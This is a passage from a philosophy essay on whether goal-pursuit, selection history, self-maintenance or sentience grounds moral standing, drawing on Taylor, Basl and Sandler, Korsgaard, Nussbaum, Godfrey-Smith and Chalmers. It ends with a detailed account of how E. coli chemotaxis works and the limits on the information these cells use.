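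Missiles pass the test, though, because engineers tried various guidance systems and kept the ones that hit the target. Basl and Sandler point out that a wheelbarrow has two handles and a thermos has a lid because somebody selected those parts for what they do. If a history of selection gives a flower a good of its own, it seems to give a wheelbarrow one as well.

Basl and Sandler look for a difference that would give a flower a good of its own but not a wheelbarrow. Insisting that being alive is the difference, without saying why it matters, only restates the biocentrist's conclusion. Responses to change and attempts at self-repair don't separate organisms from artifacts either, since a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines infected files. Basl and Sandler find no difference that would, so they conclude that selection either gives artifacts a good of their own or gives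 organisms none, and they choose to include artifacts.

Gary Varner, who also defends the interests of living things, tries to avoid this choice by counting only natural selection as a source of a thing's good. Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why an unguided process should give something a good when a guided one does not. Moosavi also cites the philosopher Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals, which hardly anyone thinks have interests, can undergo natural selection because they replicate and some kinds spread more than others.

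The selection account has strange implications for the solvent-seekers. The laboratory selected their ancestors for reaching solvent, so reaching solvent is one of their goals, and swimming into it is good for them in one respect even though it dissolves them. Now suppose that a chance mutation in a polluted ditch produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of these cells. The duplicate's ancestors were never selected for seeking solvent. If both cells swim into the same drop and die, the account implies that only the laboratory cell achieves a goal.

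Basl and Sandler know that their account has consequences like this. They discuss a flower that forms by chance and is identical to an ordinary one. It turns sunlight into sugar and attracts bees, but it has no history of selection, so on their account nothing is good or bad for it. They accept this because they know of no other account that avoids being arbitrary, but the lack of an alternative is at least as good a reason to keep looking for one.

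Basl and Sandler's account does not lead to Taylor's conclusion, because they say that a thing can have a good of its own without mattering morally. According to Moosavi, Basl later argued that interests of this kind generally do not matter. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines, and thinks she has no obligation to spare them. Since a plant's interests have the same source as a machine's, he concludes that biocentrists are wrong about plants too. Moosavi replies that the woman may have no obligation simply because machines have no interests. That is a fair reply, but it helps Taylor only if he can explain why plants have interests and machines do not.

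### Self-maintenance

Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, argues that every autopoietic (literally "self-producing") entity has a good of its own. Such an entity maintains and renews itself in ways that adapt to its surroundings, as when a bean plant in a windy place grows a thicker stem. Thermostats and missiles do not qualify, because they cannot repair themselves and only turn a narrow range of inputs into a narrow range of outputs.

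Bruckner begins with humans and deer, which everyone agrees can do well or badly. Both keep themselves alive, partly through conscious acts such as eating and partly through processes they never notice, such as making antibodies. In doing so, they treat some things as worth seeking or avoiding and ignore the rest. A deer runs from a coyote but not from a chipmunk. Bruckner suggests that things matter to the deer because of this activity. Plants do the same sort of thing without any feeling, so things matter to them as well.

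Bruckner offers this as the best explanation of the familiar cases, not as a proof. The obvious rival explanation is that antibodies are good for a deer because they spare it pain and let it go on enjoying life. In reply, he points to people who cannot feel at present, such as someone in a coma, and people born with disorders so severe that they never will. If we think things can still go well or badly for them, we need an explanation other than sentience, and he proposes self-maintenance, which they share with the rest of us.

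The coma case is weaker than it looks, since a sentientist can say that waking up would be good for the patient because of the experiences she would then have. People who will never feel anything are a harder case for sentientists, who may have to deny that these people have a good of their own. But Bruckner also has a hard case in the brain-dead patient on a ventilator, whose body can heal wounds and fight infections. By his standard, things still seem to be going well or badly for that body, and many people who grieve for the patient would disagree.

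Other self-maintaining things are harder to deal with. Moosavi describes an example from the philosopher Justin Garson, who uses panic disorder to criticize a related theory of biological functions. After one panic attack, a person watches anxiously for the next, which helps to bring it on. She also avoids the place where the attack happened, so she never learns that it is safe. The disorder keeps itself going through several distinct processes, each with its own contribution, and it can adapt by attaching to new places. Nobody thinks a cure harms the disorder. Bruckner could reply that a disorder is not an entity. But a bacterium is also a pattern that persists while its molecules come and go, so he would have to explain why the bacterium counts and the disorder does not.

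Still, self-maintenance explains why it is silly to grant a missile moral standing. The sugar a bacterium finds helps keep it in existence, while reaching a target does nothing to maintain the missile. Self-maintenance also explains why solvent is bad for the solvent-seekers even though they pursue it. They have a good of their own because they feed and repair themselves, and solvent harms them by dissolving their membranes.

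But on this account, their chasing does not explain why they have a good. They would still qualify if the laboratory removed their means of swimming. Self-maintenance may be enough to support biocentrism, but it does not justify the agency criterion, which covers the pursuit of any kind of goal. Chalmers's unfeeling astronomer might skip meals to finish her survey of the sky, even though finishing it would do nothing to maintain her. Bruckner claims only that self-maintenance is sufficient, so he can accept that the survey matters for some other reason, but he would need to say what that reason is.

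### A car that looks after itself

Bruckner accepts that some machines would qualify. He imagines a self-driving car called Tessler that plugs itself in when its battery is low and changes its own brake fluid. When it needs a part it cannot install itself, it drives to a garage, or calls a tow truck if it cannot move. Tessler feels nothing, but it maintains itself, so it has a good of its own.

Many people will say that Tessler's good is really ours, since we built it to drive us around. In reply, Bruckner imagines that humans die out and leave thousands of Tesslers behind, which go on taking monthly test drives and fixing whatever they can. He thinks driving off a cliff would still be bad for one of these cars, even though no one would need a ride.

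This thought experiment would also support including cookware, which Bruckner wants to exclude. Basl and Sandler also imagine a world without humans, and they find it plausible that leaving a cast-iron pan to soak would be bad for the pan. If imagining our absence shows that Tessler has a good of its own, it shows the same about the pan. Bruckner therefore has to rely on the contrast between a car that repairs itself and a pan that does nothing. And someone who felt that Tessler was only a machine before hearing about the extinction will probably still feel that way.

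### The lawn and the houseplant

If things can go well or badly for plants, we may owe them something. Bruckner considers a man who goes on vacation for two weeks and leaves his dog, Curly, to die of thirst, which is clearly wrong. If his houseplant, Petunia, also has a good of its own, then letting it die of thirst looks wrong too, and so does mowing the lawn, which harms many plants at once.

Bruckner first replies that a being's good does not always give others a reason to promote it. Pulling off a heist may be good for a bank robber, but plausibly nobody has even a slight reason to help. So perhaps nobody has a reason to water Petunia.

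This protects the claim that plants have a good of their own by weakening its connection to moral standing, a connection Taylor needs. And the robber does have moral standing, since we should not hurt him for fun. His case therefore shows at most that some things that are good for a being give us no reason to help, not that a being could have a good of its own and give us no reasons at all.

His second reply is that reasons vary in strength. He has a weak reason not to disturb the moles under his lawn and a stronger one to brake for a mole in front of his mower. His reason to brake for a toddler is many orders of magnitude stronger. Reasons to protect plants and machines could be so weak that almost anything outweighs them.

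To explain why they would be so weak, Bruckner cites the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who thinks that goods we never experience are worth very little. If a woman works all her life to build a company worth $10 million, and it reaches that value only after she dies, the achievement is worth far less than if she had lived to see it. Petunia never experiences anything, so all of Petunia's goods are of this minor kind.

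The reply removes the absurd duties. But accepting it means conceding a good deal to sentientists, because consciousness then accounts for nearly all the difference between killing a dog and killing a houseplant. Someone who likes that explanation may wonder why goods that nobody experiences should be worth a little rather than nothing.

### What a bacterium would be due

Taylor's version of biocentrism is harder to follow in practice than Bruckner's because it gives every organism equal worth. Gene Spitler objected that it makes killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing people. Taylor replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) that the outlook was reasonable. Self-defense might excuse taking antibiotics for a dangerous infection, but it is less clear what would excuse wiping down a kitchen counter if each bacterium on it had the same worth as a person.

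Biocentrism is easier to defend if it doesn't hold that all living things count equally, because each bacterium can then count for almost nothing. On this view, a student who pours bleach into a petri dish for no reason does something very slightly wrong. This is hard to test against our reactions, because hardly anyone can tell a tiny wrong from none at all. The solvent-seekers would have the same standing as their wild relatives, since they maintain themselves in the same way, and their makers would have no special right to waste them.

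People can reach much the same practical position without biocentrism. Terrill and Veit (2024), in *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied*, argue that if plants may have some rudimentary form of experience, they may have some moral standing, though less than animals. This view gives plants a small weight because they might be faintly sentient, without appealing to goals or self-maintenance. So even if it feels right to give plants a little weight, that does not show whether Taylor is right about the reason.

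Bruckner says that plants have interests in things without being interested in them, but having a voice in Yudkowsky's procedure requires something more like being interested. A microbiologist could list everything that is good for a bacterium, including sugar and the absence of bleach, but the bacterium has no opinion for the list to correct, as Fred does about his boxes. People who used such a list would be giving the bacterium consideration without giving it a voice.

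If someone appointed a guardian to vote on behalf of bacteria, as courts appoint guardians for infants, the votes would express the guardian's judgment about what bacteria need, because bacteria don't wish for anything. This would be true even if the guardian were bound by strict rules, which Moret's distrust of proxies might be a reason to impose.

It would be a mistake for a defender of the agency criterion to go further and treat whatever a bacterium swims toward as its wish, because a laboratory could then create wishes at will. It can grow a trillion solvent-seekers overnight in a liter of broth, which would add a trillion wishes for solvent. The following week it could change the receptor and grow a trillion bacteria that wish to avoid solvent. Counting only original goals, in Taylor's sense, would stop the laboratory from choosing what its bacteria wished for, but it could still add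 more wishes by growing more bacteria.

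## The case for requiring sentience

A sentientist can treat those trillion bacteria as evidence against the agency criterion. If a laboratory can grow that many goal-pursuers overnight, then pursuing goals is too easy to give anything moral standing, and something else, most obviously the capacity to feel, must explain why dogs and people have it.

This argument shows at most that pursuing goals in the loose sense is not enough for moral standing. Bacteria may lack feeling, but they also lack foresight and the ability to change their minds, and we can't tell from the example which of these matters. Sentientists who think pleasure is the only good can readily answer that feeling does. Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum have a harder task, because they put agency at the center of their theories and then require feeling as well.

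### How needs become ends

Korsgaard defends the moral standing of animals in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). Kant thought we have no direct duties to animals, but Korsgaard, who works in his tradition, believes his reasoning implies that we do. She argues that when we pursue an end, we treat it as worth pursuing because we matter, and we expect others to respect that. Much of what we want them to respect, such as our wish not to be hurt or hunted, concerns us as animals and not as reasoners, so we cannot consistently dismiss the same things in other animals.

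Korsgaard's earlier lecture, also called *Fellow Creatures*, supports this with a test in the style of R. M. Hare. Suppose you are about to lose your ability to reason, but you can decide now whether anyone will torture you afterward. You would hardly say that it won't matter. The test works well against Kant, but because it uses torture, it shows nothing about creatures that cannot suffer.

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard distinguishes two kinds of good to explain which creatures count morally. A functional good helps a thing perform its function. A whetstone is good for a knife because it helps the knife cut, and rain is good for a plant because the plant's function is to keep itself going. A final good is worth having for its own sake, and only final goods matter morally.

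Animals have final goods because of how they look after themselves. An animal represents its surroundings through its senses and acts on what it perceives. Korsgaard argues that for this to work, its perceptions must be valenced, meaning that things strike it as attractive or aversive, as when food looks worth getting. The animal therefore pursues what it needs, and its functional goods become final goods. Korsgaard's *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022) concludes that only beings with conscious selves have a final good.

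On this view, pleasure is a kind of perception of the good, not the good itself, and taking pleasure in the right things is part of functioning well. A dog may hate being at the vet, but the treatment is still good for her because she can appreciate the results.

In Korsgaard's theory, feeling therefore turns needs into ends, which is a better reason for requiring it than a wish to exclude bacteria. The argument is weakest in the step from "valenced" to "felt". Food attracts *E. coli* in the sense that the cell drifts toward it. If striking a creature as attractive only means causing it to approach, the bacterium qualifies. If it means feeling attractive to the creature, Korsgaard needs to explain why a creature must feel in order to steer, since the bacterium apparently steers without feeling anything.

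Korsgaard allows that a plant's movements may differ from an animal's actions only in degree, in which case plants would be agents "in a very elementary sense" and might have a final good (quoted by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith in his 2023 lecture *Boundaries of Consideration*). She goes further in a note to an earlier lecture of her own, where she is tempted to extend concern to everything that has a functional good, perhaps even machines, and says she would not regard that as a reduction to absurdity. Bock objects in *Korsgaard and Non-Sentient Life* (2014) that her argument gives us direct duties to plants and that she does not adequately consider this. She does consider it in the note, though only briefly, and seems more willing to accept the conclusion than to block it.

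### Felt striving

Nussbaum's *Justice for Animals* (2023) starts from the idea that injustice centrally involves wrongly blocking a creature's "significant striving", whether through malice or negligence. On this account, keeping a parrot in a cage too small for flight could be unjust even if the parrot were never in pain. But Nussbaum extends justice only to sentient creatures.

According to Godfrey-Smith, Nussbaum has defended the sentience requirement in two ways. In her earlier Tanner lectures, when the kind of agency she cared about seemed likely to turn up everywhere, she said that we should "admit the wisdom in Utilitarianism" and require sentience. This looks ad hoc, because utilitarians require sentience on the grounds that pleasure and suffering are what matter, and Nussbaum needs her own reason to require it.

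In her book, she argues that striving is significant only if the world looks like something to the creature and the creature feels drawn to what it seeks. Otherwise it moves toward food or away from harm as an automaton would. She leaves out plants for a separate reason, that they are not distinct individuals in the way animals are.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that she is trying to justify the sentience condition, but he thinks she offers something close to a false choice between feeling one's surroundings and merely colliding with them. An organism can respond to its surroundings in a directed way without doing either, as the evening primrose does when it sweetens its nectar at the sound of a bee. He adds that such a response need not be "mechanical" in any sense that wouldn't also apply to us.

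Nussbaum also appeals to wonder. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, she says that when we watch animals move, we imagine an "inner awareness" directing them. Even if we do, a sped-up film of a bean shoot groping for a pole can have the same effect, so wonder is a poor guide to whether a living thing feels its own striving.

### Whether feeling changes the good

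Godfrey-Smith's main objection applies to both theories. He thinks felt experience depends on nervous systems, but even single cells pursue their own good by detecting and responding to what is happening around them, so agency extends further than sentience. If the active pursuit of one's own good is what matters, it is hard to see why it should matter only in creatures with nervous systems. He argues that a creature guided by feeling seeks the same kind of good as one that isn't, though it seeks it in a different way.

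Sugar keeps both a bee and a bacterium alive, but the bee may also enjoy it. A hedonist can say that only the enjoyment matters here, which explains why the bee counts and the bacterium doesn't. Korsgaard cannot say this, because for her the good is the creature's functioning well, and enjoyment is only one part of that. So the objection damages her view more than Bentham's.

Korsgaard has another reply, however, in her discussion of aging. Most animals grow old and die even if nothing attacks them, and this may benefit their species. This raises the question of why staying alive is good for an animal and wearing out is bad for it. Korsgaard answers that a conscious animal has a self, and the self is what things are good or bad for. The animal seeks out water and enjoys it, but it doesn't seek out old age. If an organism has no point of view, nothing about it determines whether staying alive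 or wearing out is good for it.

Anyone who credits plants with a good of their own faces a real difficulty in saying what that good is. A poppy flowers, sets seed and dies within the year, and it isn't clear whether its death is a misfortune or the completion of its life. But the difficulty affects only some cases. Boiling water is bad for a poppy seedling on either view, because the seedling dies before it can set seed.

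Godfrey-Smith admits that his objection depends on his own theory of experience, in which acting comes with a simple perspective on the world but feeling requires a nervous system. Someone could insist that the perspective is enough for feeling, in which case plants and bacteria would feel too, if only faintly. He thinks this dispute is hard to resolve, so he relies on the more modest claim that for some organisms the evidence of agency is much stronger than the evidence of sentience.

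### Agency that matters only in company

Surprisingly, Godfrey-Smith himself requires sentience for moral standing. He holds that agency doesn't matter in a being that feels nothing, but that it matters a great deal in complex sentient beings, and not just because of how they feel. Suppose a man turns down a job that would make him happier because he wants to finish training as a priest. We should let him decide, for reasons other than any pleasure he takes in deciding.

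Godfrey-Smith argues that we value autonomy because it is a good basis for human social life. Human rights and liberal democracy depend on it, as do our objections to paternalism. These values apply to other animals to some extent. But he sees little motive for extending them to plants or very simple animals, because their agency is so far from anything in human society. He thinks extending them would be coherent, but that moral concern "can stop with sentience".

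He does not claim that we have to accept this view, which fits his belief that we decide on moral boundaries rather than discover them. He also concedes that it is unsystematic to treat agency as very important in some beings and as unimportant in others.

The concession leaves a further problem. Distance from human society explains why simple agency might not matter, but not why agency without feeling might not matter. A planner who keeps promises but feels nothing has agency much closer to ours than a bee's is, so by Godfrey-Smith's reasoning she should have a better claim to moral standing than the bee. He might answer that no such being is likely to exist, since he suspects that complex agency in living things always comes with feeling. That would make the question less urgent, but it wouldn't justify excluding such a being if one existed.

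Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of mind, denies that having real beliefs and desires is enough for moral standing. In a 2007 paper that Godfrey-Smith quotes, he grants that invertebrates want things and make simple plans, which others can thwart. Yet he takes it as "a fixed point" that they have no direct claims on us, and calls the contrary belief "a serious moral perversion". If he is right, the agency criterion admits too much even if thermostats are too simple to have desires, as Kagan suggests, because some creatures with desires lack standing.

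But a fixed point gives no reason to anyone who is unsure about insects. It doesn't help sentientists either, since Carruthers also says it isn't wrong to disregard invertebrates' *suffering*. And his other views don't suggest that he thinks moral standing requires feeling. He argued that Phenumb, a person whose desires have no feelings attached to them, has moral standing. Chalmers mentions this example in *Sentience and Moral Status*.

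Recent evidence also makes it less obvious that insects are beneath moral concern. Godfrey-Smith cites a 2022 experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, who let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders less when these held sweeter sugar water, and they relied on memory to make this trade-off. Researchers had already taken similar trade-offs as good evidence of pain in crustaceans. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think the result is decisive, but we would expect this behavior if the heat hurt the bees and they sometimes accepted the pain to get sweeter food.

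### Acting because one feels like it

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that agency requires sentience, which would keep an agency criterion from admitting things that can't feel. In *Feeling vs. Moving*, he responds to the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who wants moral concern to depend on agency as well as sentience. Harnad says that to act deliberately is to do something because you feel like it and not because something pushed you, so anything that doesn't feel can't act deliberately. People can describe thermostats and microbes as agents, but the description is correct only if those things feel. On this view, signs of choice or independence are just further evidence of sentience.

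If this is right, the agency criterion does not admit bacteria. Wilcox reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of pleasure, whereas Harnad treats feeling as part of what it means to do something on purpose.

In English, though, "feeling like" doing something usually means wanting to do it, and people deliberately file tax returns without feeling like it in any sense. Harnad may have in mind the feeling of doing something on purpose, which is missing when you stumble. There probably is such a feeling, but he also says that nobody knows what role feeling plays in causing behavior. So his argument doesn't rule out a being that weighs its options, forms a plan and carries it out while feeling nothing. Even if we refused to call it an agent, we would still have to ask whether it is wrong to wreck its plan.

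Harnad calls it "grotesque" to theorize about unfeeling agents while people inflict horrors on animals that certainly feel. He may be right about where philosophers should spend their time, but that doesn't show that unfeeling agents lack standing.

### The unfeeling planner

A planner without feelings is excluded, whatever her plans, if Nussbaum's significant striving has to be felt, if only conscious selves can have final goods, or if only feeling creatures can act. Someone who thinks the planner matters will reasonably complain that sentientists have excluded her by stipulation. To answer, sentientists have to say what her life lacks that would make her plans worth something to her.

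Chalmers discusses an argument by the philosopher Declan Smithies that good reasons for action come from good and bad feelings, so a being without such feelings has no good reasons to act. Smithies uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, but not because he wants to hear the news or enjoy the music. Smithies argues that Radioman has no good reason to turn radios on and doesn't really want to.

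The Radioman example is a problem for Kagan's view that a desire is a disposition to act. A thermostat's relation to warm rooms seems much like Radioman's relation to radios. Because the example is about a man, nobody can say that Smithies designed it to exclude microbes from moral standing.

Chalmers replies that the Vulcans differ from Radioman because a Vulcan scientist judges that science is important and acts on that judgment. Smithies objects that a judgment can only pass on justification it already has. Chalmers points out that the same worry could be raised about mathematical beliefs, and few people conclude that those need feelings to justify them. Wanting to hear the news is a better reason to turn on a radio than merely being disposed to turn it on, even for a listener who takes no pleasure in news. So Radioman's problem may be that he lacks a judgment that radios are worth turning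 on, rather than a feeling about them. Bacteria lack both, so a defender of agency could exclude them by requiring judgment and still admit the planner.

Chalmers is inclined to require consciousness, though not pleasure or pain. He speculates that consciousness makes satisfying a desire valuable, because things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. This resembles Korsgaard's claim that a good needs a point of view. It is probably the best reason anyone has given for such a requirement, and it has some force apart from any worry about admitting bacteria. But the explanation comes close to restating what it is supposed to explain. Someone who thinks the unfeeling planner's work matters to the planner will not accept that nothing can be meaningful to her.

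Chalmers tests his view on zombies, imaginary beings that are as much like us as possible but have no conscious experience. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, and judges fairly confidently that we should save the human. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, he is unsure what to think, though in practice he would let the chicken die. He reasons that if there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens do, it would be reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

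The first judgment shows that experience matters a great deal. Only the second case tests whether anything matters without experience, and Chalmers is unsure about that case, though he leans toward requiring consciousness.

### Faint feelings

Requiring sentience is supposed to give moral standing a boundary that agency couldn't provide, but it can do that only if sentience itself has a boundary. Harnad thinks it does. Feelings vary in intensity, as when a kick hurts more than a tap, but he holds that a creature either can feel something or can't.

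Godfrey-Smith expects sentience to fade out gradually, as life does at the level of viruses and simpler things. He describes experiments in which an electric shock leaves snails or fly larvae more sensitive in general for some time, so that they respond differently to things unrelated to the shock. In an octopus, such a widespread change in behavior is part of the evidence for pain. In animals with only tens of thousands of neurons, he sees the faintest version of it, which might be a feeling or something a little like one.

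Korsgaard also thinks selves come in degrees. She compares a stupid fish that keeps biting at a piece of floating tinsel with a clever one that gives up once it finds the tinsel can't be eaten. The clever fish was trying to get food, but it hardly matters whether we say the stupid one was trying to eat or just snapping at something bright. If having a self turns functional goods into final ones, then whether the stupid fish has a final good must also be partly a matter of degree. Sentientists then have to explain, as they asked Kagan to, why a creature just below the threshold should count for nothing.

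A related argument from Chalmers starts with Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain and seems to experience little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of good feelings. Someone like her might have only very faint good feelings, yet still think and work as other people do. If this person matters as much as anyone, it is strange that losing the last trace of feeling would make her stop mattering altogether. If she matters less, then so do real people with flat emotional lives, which Chalmers finds monstrous. The argument works only against those who require good or bad feelings for moral standing, not against those who require only consciousness, because she stays conscious throughout.

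Our uncertainty about sentience widens the boundary further. *Animal sentience and the capabilities approach to justice*, an essay on Nussbaum's book, points out that if we don't know which creatures are sentient, we don't know how many have claims of justice. OpenGlobalRights' *The radical implications of justice for animals* asks whether we should give the benefit of the doubt to anything with some chance of mattering, or only to beings with a non-negligible chance, the standard Moret uses. The more generous rule would readmit plants, and it is hard to see how it could exclude bacteria.

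If a sentience requirement admits a bacterium only because it might feel something, the bacterium could lose its standing if scientists learned more about what feeling requires. According to a review in Commonweal, Korsgaard would include a plant if experiments showed that it was sentient, and her argument would not cover oysters if they turned out not to be. A loose agency criterion would still admit the bacterium after such a discovery, because it plainly swims toward food.

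Sentience is also a poor guide to who should have a voice. Godfrey-Smith notes that a shocked snail's anxious, sensitized state may help guide its behavior without shaping any particular goal. If that state is a feeling, the snail has a claim to consideration, and people should stop shocking it. But it may not want anything definite enough to extrapolate, whereas the planner who feels nothing has decades of wishes that new information could change.

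## What bacteria, slime molds and plants do

How a bacterium swims toward food matters to the agency criterion. Kagan and Wilcox exclude bacteria by requiring more than a tendency to reach some outcome. If the simplest organisms only correct errors, as a thermostat does, defenders of the criterion can exclude them on that basis. Exclusion is harder to justify if slime molds learn from experience or pea plants weigh risks. A useful check on any striking result is to look for the simplest machine that would produce it.

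### Running and tumbling

*E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimeter wide and swims by spinning about six thin filaments. When the filaments turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, which biologists call a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. It then sets off again in a more or less random direction. Runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second, according to Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*. (Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals.)

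Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured these times in 1972 by tracking single cells under a microscope. One of their tracks, which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, shows a cell making 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, the longest lasting 3.57 seconds. Short runs were the most common, and a run that had already lasted two seconds was no more likely to end in the next instant than one that had just begun. Turner, Ping and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing Flagella while Tracking Bacteria*, found nearly the same pattern in cells of different shapes and lengths.

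When there is more food in one direction, runs that happen to go that way last longer, while runs the other way are about as long as usual, so the cell gets closer to the food without steering. Suppose for simplicity that it moves back and forth along a line at 20 micrometers per second, and that its runs average 1.2 seconds toward the food and 1 second away. Each pair of runs takes it, on average, 24 micrometers forward and 20 back, so it ends up 4 micrometers closer about every 2.4 seconds, counting the tumbles. Berg's more realistic simulation gave a similar rate, 1.7 micrometers per second, or about 8 percent of the swimming speed.

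To lengthen the right runs, the cell must detect that the concentration is rising, and it is too small to do this by comparing its front with its back. Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated that in a gradient bacteria follow easily, the concentration at the two ends of a cell differs by only one part in 10,000. At low concentrations there might be only 60 molecules near each end, and that number would fluctuate at random by about 13 percent.

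They therefore tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a new solution that was the same throughout. If it had less attractant than the old one, the cells tumbled more. If it had more, they swam unusually smoothly. Either way, they gradually went back to normal. Since no direction was better than any other, the cells must have been responding to the change over time.

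Berg's group later measured how far back the comparison goes. They fixed each cell to glass by a single filament, so that the filament's motor spun the whole cell, and released brief puffs of attractant nearby. Each puff made the motor less likely to turn clockwise for about a second and more likely to do so for the next three. The two effects were equal in size, so the cell's behavior depends on the average concentration over the last second minus the average over the three seconds before that. If the concentration is steady, the difference is zero, whether food is plentiful or scarce.

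A mechanism like this is easy to trigger even when the cells have nowhere better to go. In 1974, Brown and Berg used an enzyme to produce an attractant everywhere in the water at once, and all the runs got longer, whichever way the cells were going.

### A few seconds of memory

Comparing the present with the past requires a fast process and a slow one. In the fast process, attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface and makes a nearby enzyme, CheA, less active. CheA triggers a chemical signal that makes the motors turn clockwise, which causes tumbling, so the cell tumbles less when CheA is less active.

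The slow process undoes this effect. Other enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again even though the attractant is still there. If the attractant then disappears, the receptors have too many methyl groups, and the cell tumbles more until enzymes remove the extra ones. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the attractant concentration a few seconds earlier. Berg reports that mutants without these enzymes lack the slow part of the response.

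Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that bacterial chemotaxis adapts through integral feedback control, a standard engineering method. In cruise control, for example, a simple controller might open the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below the chosen speed. On a long hill, the car would settle slightly below that speed, because the extra throttle would vanish if the shortfall did. An integral controller adds up the shortfall over time and keeps opening the throttle until no shortfall remains.

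In the cell, let *a* be the activity of CheA, *a₀* its normal activity, and *m* the number of methyl groups. In simplified form, *m* changes at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a₀* − *a*),

where *k* is a positive constant. If attractant pushes *a* below *a₀*, then *m* rises and brings *a* back up. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when *a* equals *a₀*, and that is true at any concentration of attractant. Activity therefore returns exactly to normal, whereas a controller without the running total would leave it slightly off.

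The return to normal also stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved vary greatly. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* connects this to the cell's ability to measure rates of change, which depends on methylation and hardly at all on the rest of the pathway. Adaptation keeps the receptors useful over a wide range of concentrations. As *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains, the cell responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

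Unlike a basic thermostat, the bacterium keeps a record of past conditions through integral feedback. But many inexpensive electronic controllers do too, and nobody thinks this makes them want anything.

The quantity that this feedback keeps constant is also a surprising one. It holds CheA's activity at a set level, not the amount of food around the cell or inside it. Once a cell has adapted to a rich supply of an attractant such as aspartate, it tumbles about as often as it would in a poor one. If something stops it from climbing a gradient, it also goes back to tumbling at the normal rate. By contrast, a thermostat in a room with an open window keeps the heater running. So if an aim has to make some lasting difference inside the thing that has it, the thermostat has a slightly better claim to an unmet aim than the bacterium's swimming system does. (Starvation changes a bacterium in many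 other ways, but those changes are not part of this mechanism.)

### Sugar they cannot use

In the 1960s, many biologists thought bacteria detected the energy they got from food, not the food itself. Julius Adler tested this idea in a 1969 paper, which Lecuit reproduces. He filled thin glass tubes with different chemicals, put each tube into a suspension of *E. coli*, and counted the bacteria inside after an hour.

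Some of Adler's bacteria were mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to use galactose, a sugar, but they still swam strongly toward it. Normal bacteria ignored some chemicals they could live on, such as glycerol. Serine drew about 194,000 cells into a tube, but pyruvate, one of the first things a cell makes from serine, drew none. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves and that using a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for swimming toward it.

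Earlier, Adler and two colleagues had separated swimming from feeding in another way, by isolating 40 mutants that swam well but did not gather around attractants. The one they studied most closely grew at a normal rate and used up the serine around it without following the serine gradient.

The galactose mutants are a real version of the imaginary solvent-seekers, except that galactose is useless to them rather than deadly. If we identify a bacterium's goal by what it swims toward, the mutants' goal is galactose. If we say the goal is nourishment, they pursue it badly, and nothing in this mechanism can correct them. A hiker who finds a spring dry will probably look for water somewhere else, but the mutants keep swimming toward galactose even though it doesn't feed them.

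Adler's result does not cover all bacterial movement. In 1997, two research groups identified Aer, a receptor in *E. coli* that responds to the reactions that give the cell energy. It helps the cell move to where those reactions run well, such as places with a suitable amount of oxygen. A food can therefore attract a cell by giving it energy, and can stop attracting it if the cell can no longer use the food.

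Energy sensing fits the biocentrist's view better, because it links the bacterium's movement to something that keeps the bacterium alive. But it is still feedback control. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low also responds to its own energy supply.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

A bacterium needs very little information to find food. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To tell before each tumble whether it was moving up or down a gradient, a cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second.

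Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information a cell gets about changes in the concentration of an attractant. They held hundreds of cells in place, raised or lowered the concentration by 10 percent, and used fluorescent proteins to follow CheA's activity. They also measured the random fluctuations in that activity and tracked free-swimming cells to see what changes in concentration a cell normally meets. In a shallow gradient, a cell gets about a hundredth of a bit per second. Someone who got a hundredth of a bit of information about each yes-or-no question would answer about 56 percent correctly.

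They also derived an upper limit on how fast a cell can climb, given the information it receives:

*v*/*v₀* ≤ *F*√(*I* ln 2 / 12*D*).

Here *v* is how fast the cell moves up the gradient, *v₀* is its swimming speed, and *I* is the information it gets in bits per second. *D* measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. *F* depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information to climb twice as fast. With a hundredth of a bit per second, it can climb at up to about 6 percent of its swimming speed. The measured cells climbed at about 66 percent of the maximum speed possible with the little information they had.

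Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that E. coli loses most of the useful information in arriving molecules to noisy chemistry inside the cell. Physicists had long suspected that the random arrival of the molecules was responsible, since even a perfect sensor would have to average over them. The cell captures only about 1 percent of the information in shallow gradients and about 10 percent in the steepest gradient they considered. A separate estimate in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) roughly agrees with the 1 percent figure.

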